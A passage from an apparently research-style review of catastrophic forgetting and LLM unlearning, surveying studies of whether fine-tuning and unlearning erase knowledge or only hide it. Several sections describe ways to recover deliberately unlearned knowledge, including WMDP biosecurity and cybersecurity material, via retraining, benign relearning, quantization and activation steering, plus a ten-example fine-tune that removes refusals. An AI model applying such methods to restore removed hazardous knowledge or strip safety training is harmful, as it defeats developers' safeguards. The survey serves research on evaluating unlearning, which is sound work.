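When the researchers used the answers with the smallest shift, supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, they used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and the two models had matching balances of learning and forgetting. These tests are much stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the target answers while keeping the training method the same. The results suggest that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it starts from answers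 the model already gives.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting with rewards of 0 or 1, that reinforcement learning finds the solution closest to the original model among all perfect solutions. The proof uses the swapped version of the divergence, which predicted forgetting slightly less well in the digit experiment (93%). The proof doesn't explain why a shift on the new task should damage old knowledge, and the researchers say they don't know the mechanism.

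Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning in released reasoning models. Those models also differed in their data and starting points, so the finding doesn't refute the controlled result. It suggests that such differences can easily hide the advantage of reinforcement learning in practice.

The shift from the original model may also explain why size often helps. In the simplified setting, if a model gives correct answers with probability $p$, the smallest shift that makes it always correct is $\log(1/p)$. A small model that starts at 20% needs a shift of about 1.6, while a large one that starts at 60% needs about 0.5. The large model could then reach the same score with less change to its other behavior. Supervised fine-tuning might remove this advantage if the training answers are written in a style the large model would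 rarely use.

This extension to model size is only a hypothesis. The main language experiments all used a single size, and the researchers say the relationship is unknown for the largest models. Plotting forgetting against KL divergence for several sizes of the same model family could test it. If every size fell on the same curve, larger models would forget less only because they need a smaller shift. If larger models forgot less at the same shift, something else about their size would have to be reducing the forgetting.

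## Whether ordinary fine-tuning erases knowledge or only access to it

When a fine-tuned model fails a question it used to answer, the information is often still in its weights, at least early in training. Several experiments have recovered lost answers without retraining the model on them. Longer training does seem to destroy knowledge, though, and test scores fall whether knowledge is destroyed or only inaccessible. Harmon and colleagues, for instance, warn that their measure may count knowledge as forgotten when a model still has it but no longer shows it.

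### The same fact asked in two ways

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) argue that fine-tuning skews which task a model infers from a prompt, and that the old ability survives and can be brought back with a different prompt.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, tested the same knowledge in two forms. In the knowledge form, the model continues a sentence such as "The capital city of Japan is". In the instruction form, it picks the number or letter of the right answer from a list. After they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on six tasks in a row, including code completion, meeting summaries and arithmetic, its average accuracy on four general tests fell by 10.24 points in the instruction form but rose by 1.93 points in the knowledge form.

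This is good evidence that the model kept most of what it knew, because the test involves no retraining that could have taught the facts again. But the model could have lost some individual facts despite the small average gain, and the researchers tested only one model.

They also put worked examples in the prompt, which usually helps, but in the fine-tuned model this lowered accuracy by another 14.67 points on average. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, found an extreme case. After a series of classification tasks, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 47.4% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage. With five examples in the prompt it scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing among four endings. Anyone who ran only the five-example test would have concluded that the model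 had lost the ability completely.

The same researchers partly reversed the forgetting by intervening inside the model. They averaged the output of each of ten attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) while the original model did a task from examples. They then summed these averages to get a single vector that represents the task, called a function vector. Adding the original HellaSwag vector to one layer of a fine-tuned model raised its score by 7.3 points on average. Subtracting the vector of the newly learned task raised one score from 39.5% to 49.1%.

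The vector is the same for every question, so the individual answers must come from the fine-tuned model. The researchers report the best result from five possible layers, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

### Retraining on half of the old facts

Another approach is to retrain a model on some of the old facts and test it on the rest, as Deeb and Roger did after unlearning. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this with invented people, so they knew exactly what the model had learned and when. They pretrained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people (Task 0), and next to answer questions about 20,000 new people (Task 1).

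Within 150 steps of Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers took copies of the model from many points in training, fine-tuned each copy for one pass on half of the Task 0 data, and tested it on the other half. The copy from 150 steps into Task 1 scored close to 100% on that half, and the copy from the end of Task 1 scored 96%. This test was also stricter, since it required the whole answer to match, while the 10% figure required only the first token to be right.

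Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting", by which they mean that the model kept the knowledge but lost its task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to the task.

The layers nearest the input mattered most. The researchers compared the directions in which training moved the weights and found that the first 150 steps of Task 1 changed them in nearly the same space as Task 0 had. They interpret this as training undoing the earlier alignment. Later steps moved the weights in very different directions, especially in the layers nearest the input and in the input embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors.

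They offer a simplified mathematical reason why such changes can hide information without destroying it. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $X$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $Y = WX$, and fine-tuning adds a change $\Delta W$ for which $W^{\top}\Delta W = 0$. The output then shifts by $\Delta Y = \Delta W X$, and

$$Y^{\top}\Delta Y = X^{\top}W^{\top}\Delta W X = 0$$

The shift is orthogonal to everything the layer used to produce, so it adds to the old signal without erasing it. Later layers may process the combined signal incorrectly because they were trained without the shift. This calculation covers a single linear layer, and the condition on $\Delta W$ holds only roughly in the real model's bottom layers.

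Freezing the bottom seven layers during Task 1, and stopping training once the model had learned the new people, left Task 0 accuracy at 44%, compared with 11% after ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing in 20% of the old data gave 77%. Freezing layers can also hinder new learning. In a separate test of editing facts in Llama-3-8B, freezing the bottom three layers throughout lowered the success rate from 62% to 54%.

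### When quick recovery is misleading

Zheng and colleagues also describe a much faster recovery. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that made it a fully obedient assistant, and its score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning it on ten refusals raised the score to about 99%.

This result is weaker evidence than the one with invented people. Refusing is a simple, general behavior, and a model with no safety training might also learn it from ten examples. Without testing such a model, we can't conclude from this result that the original safety training survived.

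Factual knowledge raises the same difficulty, because retaining related facts can speed up relearning. A model that had lost Australia's capital but retained the location of its parliament would probably learn the capital faster than a model with no knowledge of the country. Fast relearning would therefore show that the model had retained something useful, but not necessarily the lost fact.

Using invented people avoids this problem. One person's birthday gives no clue to a stranger's, so retraining on half of the data can't supply the answers to the other half. It can only teach the model how to answer that type of question. The speed of recovery therefore matters much less here, although the retraining was not short, covering about 300,000 questions at one per attribute.

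### Answers that return without the old facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that some old facts came back while the model trained only on new ones. They pretrained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as hometown, they randomly assigned half of the possible answers to group A and the other half to group B. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

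Recall of group B suffered little. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups fell slowly and steadily, without a collapse.

The explanation starts with how similar the questions are. Every question about a hometown has nearly the same wording, so a training step on one person also changes the model's internal state for everyone else. In a minimal version of the model, the state $h_a$ for an old fact moves during fine-tuning at approximately this rate:

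$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much the questions have in common, and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old states move together. If every new person comes from a city in group B's half, this shared movement favors those cities, and they outscore the correct answers for group A. The differences between the old states, which distinguish one person from another, hardly change.

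The recovery depends on normalization, a standard step that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, the part that identifies each person shrinks as the shared part grows. This does no harm while the model still gets the new people wrong, but once it has learned them individually, the shared part drowns out the correct answers. Training then reverses the shift, and many of group A's answers return.

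The researchers tested this by subtracting the average change in output scores for group A. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. They attribute the decline to changes that differ from fact to fact, which accumulate and don't reverse. Zheng and colleagues may have observed a similar average shift as lost task alignment.

Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, using facts it already knew. When they fine-tuned it on invented people with randomly chosen answers, the old facts again collapsed, recovered and eroded. When they fine-tuned it on real products and their manufacturers, the old facts never recovered during training, even after the model had learned all the new ones. This is probably because the type of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the shared shift remains useful.

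Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix in many directions at once. When the researchers removed only the strongest direction from each change, the model trained on products recovered most of the old facts that its answers suggested it had lost for good. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

This edit uses the original weights to work out what changed, which complicates the result. Undoing the whole change would restore every old fact, whether or not the fine-tuned weights still contained it. Undoing one direction is a much smaller intervention, and the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited one had when it knew equally many new facts. The recovery during training on invented people is still cleaner evidence, because it didn't use the original weights.

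### Loss that remains after retraining

Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, looked for the point where recovery stops working. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for ten epochs (passes over the data) on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. At each stage, they tried to restore the model by training it for one epoch on ordinary web text like its pretraining data. The text was about 40,000 passages, with as many tokens as one epoch of the instruction data. They chose passages that a Llama model already predicted well, so that training on them would add as little new knowledge as possible.

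During the first four epochs, most of the fine-tuned models scored below the original on MMLU and on ARC, a second multiple-choice test, but matched or beat it after restoration. The researchers call this recoverable drop "pseudo forgetting". After four epochs, even the restored models stayed clearly below the original, which the researchers call "actual forgetting".

Some of their other measurements make this second stage more credible. Restoration brought the model's predictions on web text close to the original's again, so unfamiliarity with plain text probably doesn't explain the late gap. The fine-tuned models still gave more than 95% of their probability to answers in the right format, so their errors came from choosing the wrong option. They were also becoming more confident and memorizing more of the instruction data, and the researchers suggest that these changes caused the loss.

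The experiment is less conclusive than the names of its stages suggest. One epoch of training on web text might be too little to bring back knowledge the model still has. That training can also do some damage of its own, and it might teach the model a few of the tested facts. The researchers compared the restored models with the unchanged original, but a fair comparison would have given the original the same extra training.

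Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar order of events by examining the model's internals. They pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, much as "color" and "colour" are two spellings of one word. They then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the expansions.

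The models soon stopped producing the missing expansions. But when one appeared in the input, their internal state was still almost the same as for an equivalent expansion, and they could still use it to predict what came next. This similarity and the ability to predict deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training. A transformer pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

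The delay comes from the difference between steady and random movement. With learning rate $\eta$, steps that all push in one direction cover a distance of about $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. Steps in random directions mostly cancel and cover only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to cover a fixed distance $d$ is therefore

$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{d^2}{\eta^2}$$

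The measured time until the model stopped producing the missing expansions grew in proportion to $1/\eta$, and the time until its internal representations broke down grew in proportion to $1/\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate $\eta$ therefore doubles the first time and quadruples the second. This may be part of why Zheng and colleagues could still recover 96% after tens of thousands of steps, since they fine-tuned at a quarter of the learning rate that Zhang, Cao and colleagues used, but the models and data were too different to be sure.

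Limited capacity is another reason to expect real loss. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned small, heavily pretrained models on Spanish. If those models were full, they couldn't have stored the new language and still kept all their English in hidden form. But the researchers measured only the models' predictions, so they didn't directly test whether any of the lost English was still there.

### Does more survive in larger models?

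Zhang, Cao and colleagues compared two model sizes and concluded that larger models are more likely to lose knowledge. When they repeated the experiment with Llama-2-13B, restoration stopped working after two epochs, compared with four for the smaller model. On these figures, three epochs of fine-tuning would leave the smaller model's knowledge recoverable but not all of the larger one's.

This comparison is weak evidence because it involves one pair of models from one family, and the scores differ by only a few points. The paper also gives one learning rate for instruction tuning, and a larger model may learn the instruction data faster at the same rate.

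The turning point is also a poor measure of how fast knowledge disappears. The restored models began above the original, so the turning point depends on the size of that early gain as well as the rate of later loss. Suppose, hypothetically, that both models lose half a point per epoch, but restoration first puts the smaller one 2 points above its original score and the larger one 1 point above. The smaller model would fall back to its original score after four epochs and the larger one after two, even though both were losing knowledge at the same rate.

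Jiang, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the chat versions of the same two Llama-2 models on three series of tasks. The table shows how many points each model's average score on four general tests changed:

| New tasks | 7B, no examples in prompt | 13B, no examples | 7B, five examples | 13B, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | −4.48 | +2.38 | −19.60 | −4.90 |
| Writing text | −3.35 | −5.13 | −9.48 | −12.18 |
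| A mixture | −3.39 | +4.66 | −12.91 | −4.73 |

The larger model did better in two of the three series and worse in the third. These are ordinary test scores, so they don't measure how much hidden knowledge either model had left.

The other studies of hidden knowledge provide little evidence about the effect of model size. Jiang, Li and colleagues tested one model, and Palit and colleagues tested one pretrained model alongside their small artificial ones. The belief that larger models keep more latent knowledge after fine-tuning is therefore inferred from the capacity argument and from studies in which larger models forgot less. Repeating the test by Zheng and colleagues on models of several sizes, with the same invented people and with every model learning the new ones equally well, would directly measure whether larger models keep more.

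## The case that unlearning mostly hides knowledge

Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can hide facts by accident. Researchers have also recovered many facts that developers tried to remove with gradient-based unlearning, without showing the model the answers again, even though training directly against those facts should be harder to reverse. The best evidence comes from Deeb and Roger, who in 2024 retrained unlearned models on some of their lost facts and recovered most of the others.

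### Retraining on some facts and testing the rest

The method needs facts that can't be inferred from one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help anyone guess that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. Deeb and Roger randomly split a set of such facts into two parts, $T$ and $V$, and make the model unlearn both. They then fine-tune it on $T$ and test it on $V$.

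Like the test by Zheng and colleagues, this one separates recovery from fresh teaching, because $T$ contains no clue to the answers in $V$. Retraining on $T$ can still bring out those answers because the same procedure suppressed both parts, so undoing the suppression of $T$ tends to undo it for $V$ too. The retraining can also be fairly long, whereas when the facts overlap, researchers have to keep it short or risk teaching the model the answers.

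Deeb and Roger describe the developer's goal as a contest with an attacker:

$$U^* = \arg\min_{U}\; \max_{\text{attack}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\right]$$

The attacker has the unlearned weights $U_{T\cup V}(\theta)$ and the facts in $T$. The best unlearning method $U^*$ leaves the strongest attacker with the lowest accuracy on $V$, averaged over random splits. The researchers mainly tried one attack, retraining on $T$, and a stronger attack might recover more.

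They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Where the model learned the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, regrouped into ten categories with little in common | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, after strict filtering for overlap | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning |

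In each experiment, $T$ had 628 questions and $V$ had 157. The main model was Llama 3 8B. The researchers tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and a third method that trains the model on false statements made from the wrong answer options. They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model, because real unlearning should remove a fact in every format. The main results include only runs in which the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set.

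### What came back

RMU and gradient ascent both cut accuracy on the forget set substantially, and training on false statements cut it less. After retraining on $T$, accuracy on $V$ returned close to its original level for all three methods and all three pretrained datasets. Deeb and Roger summarize this as a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

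It was above 88% in every case. The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format could raise any model's score.

The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. In a made-up example, if the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one scores 70.4%, the recovery rate is 88%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing leaves 55 and 45.4, so the unlearned model has recovered about 83% of the original's accuracy above chance. The correction lowers the rate a little, but most of the knowledge still comes back.

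To test whether the retain term protects too much of the model for unlearning to remove anything, the researchers made RMU much stronger on the Years dataset, until the model's accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the level of guessing. After retraining, its accuracy on the historical dates was still high. Retraining often recovered the unlearned knowledge even when they dropped the retain term completely.

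They also tested the method on a model they knew was hiding facts. They fine-tuned only the first half of its layers on invented birthdays until it got 98% right. Then they froze that half and trained the second half to suppress some of the birthdays and keep others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, but the information was still in the frozen layers. Retraining on some of the suppressed birthdays raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%. This shows that the method can find hidden knowledge even when the model hides only some facts of the same kind.

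Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the Zephyr model that RMU's developers released. It worked on a model trained with RepNoise only after a longer search for good training settings. RepNoise adds noise to a model's internal representations to make harmful fine-tuning harder.

These scores come from two runs of 157 test questions each, so their margin of error is up to about 5.5 percentage points. They are also the best results from six learning rates and six passes over the data, chosen by accuracy on $V$ itself, which probably raises them slightly. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a recovery rate of 88%.

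### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

The results differed for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but below 35% after gradient ascent with a retain term and after training on false statements.

A recovery rate of 35% is close to no recovery. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best score on the held-out ones was 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a 35% recovery rate means a score of about 35%, which is barely higher.

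An earlier version of their paper reported the opposite, that retraining seemed to recover the unlearned facts. But its list of birthdays included some names more than once, with different years. A reviewer's question led the researchers to the error, and most of the recovery disappeared when they removed the duplicates. The claim that unlearning mostly hides knowledge therefore has much better support for facts learned in pretraining than for facts learned in fine-tuning.

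Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Repetition could also matter, because the date of a famous event may appear in thousands of training documents, in many contexts, while an invented birthday appears only in the few sentences that unlearning later targets. The comparison uses one fine-tuned dataset, and invented birthdays differ from historical events in other ways besides how the model learned them.

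A low recovery rate doesn't prove the facts are gone, either. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on $T$ might reveal nothing about $V$.

### Relearning from loosely related text

Retraining on $T$ requires some of the material that the developer tried to remove. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that public text on a related subject can be enough. They call this "benign relearning" because the new text looks harmless and doesn't contain the answers.

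In one experiment, researchers used LoRA adapters to unlearn WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity material from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on general public information. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Before unlearning, the model had scored 5.92.

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Score after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.2 |
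| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 1 | 5.08 |

Hu and colleagues report that material unlearned with LoRA is easier to recover than material unlearned by updating all the weights. But updating all the weights didn't prevent recovery either. In one test of gradient ascent with full updates, the score rose from 1.27 to 6.2.

The scores are weaker evidence than multiple-choice scores would be, because GPT-4 graded how relevant and helpful each answer seemed. An unlearned model may score 1 because it writes gibberish. Further training on almost any normal text could make it fluent again, so some of the improvement may come from fluency rather than recovered knowledge.

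The result of a test with copyrighted text is harder to explain that way. Hu and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, then used gradient ascent or another method to make the model unlearn it. They then fine-tuned the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione that included no sentences from the excerpt. When they gave the model the first half of a passage, its continuation overlapped with the real one much more than it had before this fine-tuning, and it sometimes reproduced the text word for word. Nobody could work out the exact wording of a novel from facts about its characters, so the model must still have contained at least some of the text.

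They then ran a simpler experiment to see how related text could have this effect. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorize lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared several times, then applied unlearning to the lists until the model never produced the pair. They retrained it on the same lists, cut off right after "Anthony". "Mark" became more likely after "Anthony" again, even though the retraining didn't target it.

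Unlearning losses usually lower the probability of each token given the tokens before it. This can stop the model from starting a memorized sequence without removing the associations it learned between the sequence's tokens. Once retraining restores the first part, the model can generate the rest.

Retraining recovered strongly linked pairs far more often than weakly linked ones. After 17 steps, the pair returned in every test if it had appeared seven times in each original list, in 97% of tests if it had appeared five times, and in 23% if three times. A pair that had appeared only once never returned. If facts behave like pairs of names, this could partly explain why pretrained facts are easier to recover than invented birthdays, although Hu and colleagues did not test that.

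Their attack recovered book titles and character names more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after more unlearning steps. When the model had been unlearned with RMU, the attack restored its ability to answer multiple-choice questions but not its ability to complete sentences from the forgotten material. A high multiple-choice score after RMU therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can use the same knowledge in free text.

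### The wording may matter more than the subject

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that similar sentence structure is the main reason some text helps a model recover lost answers. The BLUR benchmark had appeared to show that shared subject matter helps, as when text about Harry Potter helps a model remember Harry Potter. In BLUR, text closer to the forgotten subject brought back more of the lost answers.

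Yoon and colleagues noticed that BLUR's sets of related text were different sizes. BLUR trained the model for a fixed number of passes over each set, so larger sets produced more weight updates. When Yoon and colleagues allowed the same number of updates for every set and recorded the best result along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

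They then compared subject and structure directly. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on TOFU's fictitious authors and unlearned ten of them. The test was whether the model could give an author's full name from a description, such as the author's birthplace and date of birth. They retrained it on one of two sets:

- **Same subject:** other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
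- **Same structure:** questions asking for the full names of different authors, such as one born in Taipei.

To measure structural similarity, they used the smallest number of single-character edits $d(s_1, s_2)$ that turns one sentence into the other:

$$\text{Similarity}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of characters in the sentence. Identical sentences score 1. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the same-structure set and 0.23 for the same-subject set.

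With all three unlearning methods, retraining on the same-structure set recovered more names than retraining on the same-subject set. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-subject set recovered no names, even though its questions could contain the names the model had lost. The same-structure set recovered names within a few updates, and none of its answers included the forgotten authors. This is strong evidence that the unlearned model still had the names.

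Yoon and colleagues traced the effect to the standard wording of the answers. They separated that wording, such as "The full name of the author is", from the name itself and found that unlearning increased the loss on the wording more than on the name. TOFU's questions and answers repeat the same phrases, so many unlearning updates make those phrases less likely. Retraining on other authors restores the phrases, and the model then often gives the correct name.

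This resembles the shared shift that Palit and colleagues found in ordinary fine-tuning. It may also help explain Deeb and Roger's results, since $T$ and $V$ used the same multiple-choice format. That wouldn't weaken their conclusion about hidden knowledge, because the format contains no information about when Pac-Man came out.

To test their explanation, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the forget set in many ways before unlearning. Unlearning then raised the loss about equally for names and standard wording. After 50 steps of unlearning, retraining on the same-structure set no longer recovered any names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. On the retain set, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones rose from 0.10 to 0.41.

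The experiment supports their account because it changed the wording but not the facts. It doesn't establish that paraphrasing removes the names, because the retraining questions now had much less in common with the unlearned ones, so retraining on them may no longer have reversed the suppression.

### Recovery by rounding the weights

If unlearning changes the weights only slightly, recovering the knowledge might not need any training. Developers often make a model cheaper to run by quantizing it, which means rounding each weight to one of a limited set of values. Suppose those values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.312 to 0.327. Both round to 0.3, so quantization erases the change. If this happens to enough weights, quantizing the unlearned model could produce almost the same model as quantizing the original.

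Zhang, Wang and colleagues report in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) that rounding a model's weights to lower precision can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. This is especially clear evidence that the knowledge was hidden, since rounding adds no text from which the model could relearn it. But the recovery depends on how much unlearning changes the weights, so a method that made larger changes could prevent it.

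### Watching recovery in a small network

Nobody can yet read a fact directly from the weights of a large language model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two-layer networks small enough to inspect. Each network learned a logical formula with several clauses, such as "$x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are all true", and had to answer yes if the input satisfied at least one. Each clause stands for a fact, and the first-layer weights show which variables it contains.

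The researchers made each network unlearn a clause while still recognizing the others. They used three methods:

- **Gradient ascent** raised the loss on examples of the target clause.
- **Task vectors** first trained the network further on the target clause, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original weights.
- **Distillation** trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on data without the target clause.

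They then fine-tuned each network only on the other clauses. The table shows how often a network could again recognize at least 80% of the inputs that satisfied the lost clause. Cosine distance measures the difference in direction between the original and unlearned weights, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular.

| Method | Cosine distance after unlearning | Recovered, clauses with separate variables | Recovered, clauses with shared variables |
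|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.002 or less | 46% | 83% |
| Task vectors | 0.003 to 0.017 | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | About 1 | 0% | 6% |

Gradient ascent and task vectors had barely changed the direction of the weights, and those networks often recovered the clause without a single example of it. The distilled networks, which had new weights, almost never did. They are only a rough substitute for reference models. Even fine-tuning on a mixture of all the clauses didn't teach them the missing one, so they may have been unusually hard to teach.

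The recovery measure also has a weakness. It counts how often the network answers yes when the target clause is true, so a network that started answering yes more often to every kind of input would also score higher.

Kodama and colleagues next asked whether fine-tuning had retraced the path of the unlearning update or happened to restore the clause by random drift. For each neuron and clause, let $d_0$ be the difference between the unlearned and original weights, and $d_f$ the difference between the unlearned weights and those after recovery training. They split $d_f$ into a part $d_f^{\parallel}$ that lies along the line of $d_0$ and a part at right angles to it. The parallel fraction is

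$$\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert d_f \rVert}$$

Suppose unlearning changes only the first of two weights, and recovery training then moves the first by 0.12 and the second by 0.05. The total movement has length 0.13, so the parallel fraction is $0.12/0.13$, or about 0.92.

When the networks trained on unrelated clauses after unlearning with task vectors, the average parallel fraction was between 0.96 and 1.00. After gradient ascent, it was between 0.77 and 0.99. The clauses had four to eight variables, and random movement would give an average of only about 0.42 with four variables and 0.29 with eight, the same as for two random directions in that many dimensions.

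These values rule out random drift fairly well, but they don't fully establish that training reversed the unlearning. The parallel fraction doesn't depend on sign, so moving further from the original weights counts as much as moving back toward them. The variables in a clause also have nearly interchangeable roles, so many kinds of training might change their weights by similar amounts. Two updates could then be parallel even if neither reversed the other. Still, the values and the recovered answers together make reversal the most likely explanation.

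The result is only suggestive for large language models. These networks had 16 to 64 input variables and separate, precisely defined clauses, while a language model may spread one fact over many layers and use the same neurons for unrelated facts. Sharing neurons could make accidental recovery more likely, as sharing variables between clauses did in these networks. But it could also cause retraining on other material to damage the old fact further. Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

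### Early layers and a common suppression signal

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, fine-tuned the models on all the authors in one language, and then made them unlearn 1% of the authors. Their main method trained the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know" over the correct answers. They also tried gradient ascent and NPO.

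Xiang and colleagues gave a model the same questions before and after unlearning and compared its activations at each layer. In the early and middle layers, the activations pointed in almost the same direction as before unlearning. They diverged mainly in the later layers, where the model turns its internal representation into words. The researchers take this as a sign that the model still retrieves the information and that unlearning stops it from expressing the answer.

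Similar early layers don't by themselves show that the knowledge survived unlearning. A model that had lost a fact would still need to process the question, so its early layers might change little. Even unrelated questions produced very similar activations in these models. The similarity was also less clear in another analysis, which reduced the activations to their two main directions of variation. For Chinese questions, the activations before and after unlearning were clearly separate by layer 10.

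The same analysis distinguished the unlearned model from the base model, which had not been trained on any of the authors. Xiang and colleagues see this as further evidence that unlearning didn't remove the knowledge. But the unlearned model had also been fine-tuned on the other 99% of the authors, which could account for the difference. A model fine-tuned only on that 99% would have made a fairer comparison.

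Their recovery experiment is much more convincing. They took the fine-tuned model and made a second copy unlearn a different group of authors. The average difference between the copy's activations and the fine-tuned model's gave a direction $g$ for each layer. They then subtracted this direction from the activations $h$ of the first unlearned model while it answered questions:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,g$$

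The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, which the researchers applied to three consecutive layers at a time without altering the weights.

This restored about 50% of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random vectors had a much smaller and less consistent effect. The direction came from questions about other authors and was the same for every question, so it couldn't have supplied the missing answers. Directions calculated from English questions also recovered some answers in other languages, which suggests that unlearning had added a fairly general suppression signal.

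The 50% and 90% figures are upper estimates, because the researchers chose the strength of the change using the forget set itself. The main method also makes suppression especially likely, since it teaches the model to refuse, and a single direction might cancel that refusal. But gradient ascent and NPO, which do not teach refusal, showed the same general pattern. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) also recovered many answers just by changing the prompt.

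Xiang and colleagues studied models far closer to widely used language models than a two-layer network is, but they removed simple facts about only two invented authors at a time, so their results may not apply to larger forget sets or complex knowledge. The facts also came from fine-tuning, and Xiang and colleagues warn that pretrained facts may respond differently. Deeb and Roger's birthday results suggest that pretrained facts would be easier to recover. But those results also show that some methods can leave fine-tuned facts almost unrecoverable by retraining, whereas the facts about the invented authors often came back. The two experiments used different forget sets, unlearning strengths and recovery methods, so it isn't clear which of these made the difference.

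## The case that unlearning can remove knowledge, and that recovery tests can overstate what remains

Deeb and Roger could not recover most of the invented birthdays after two of their three unlearning methods, which suggests that gradient-based unlearning sometimes removes facts. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, report similar resistance to recovery for real historical facts from pretraining, which Deeb and Roger had recovered easily. Recovery tests can also overstate what remains. A model's score may rise again because further training repaired its general ability, or because the model worked out the answer afresh.

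### A gentler way to train a refusal

Singh and colleagues call their method JensUn. It trains the model to answer questions from the forget set with "No idea", while keeping its predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. Other methods also teach refusals, but JensUn uses a different loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures the distance between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

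$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. Unlike the KL divergence, JSD has an upper limit. The full objective is

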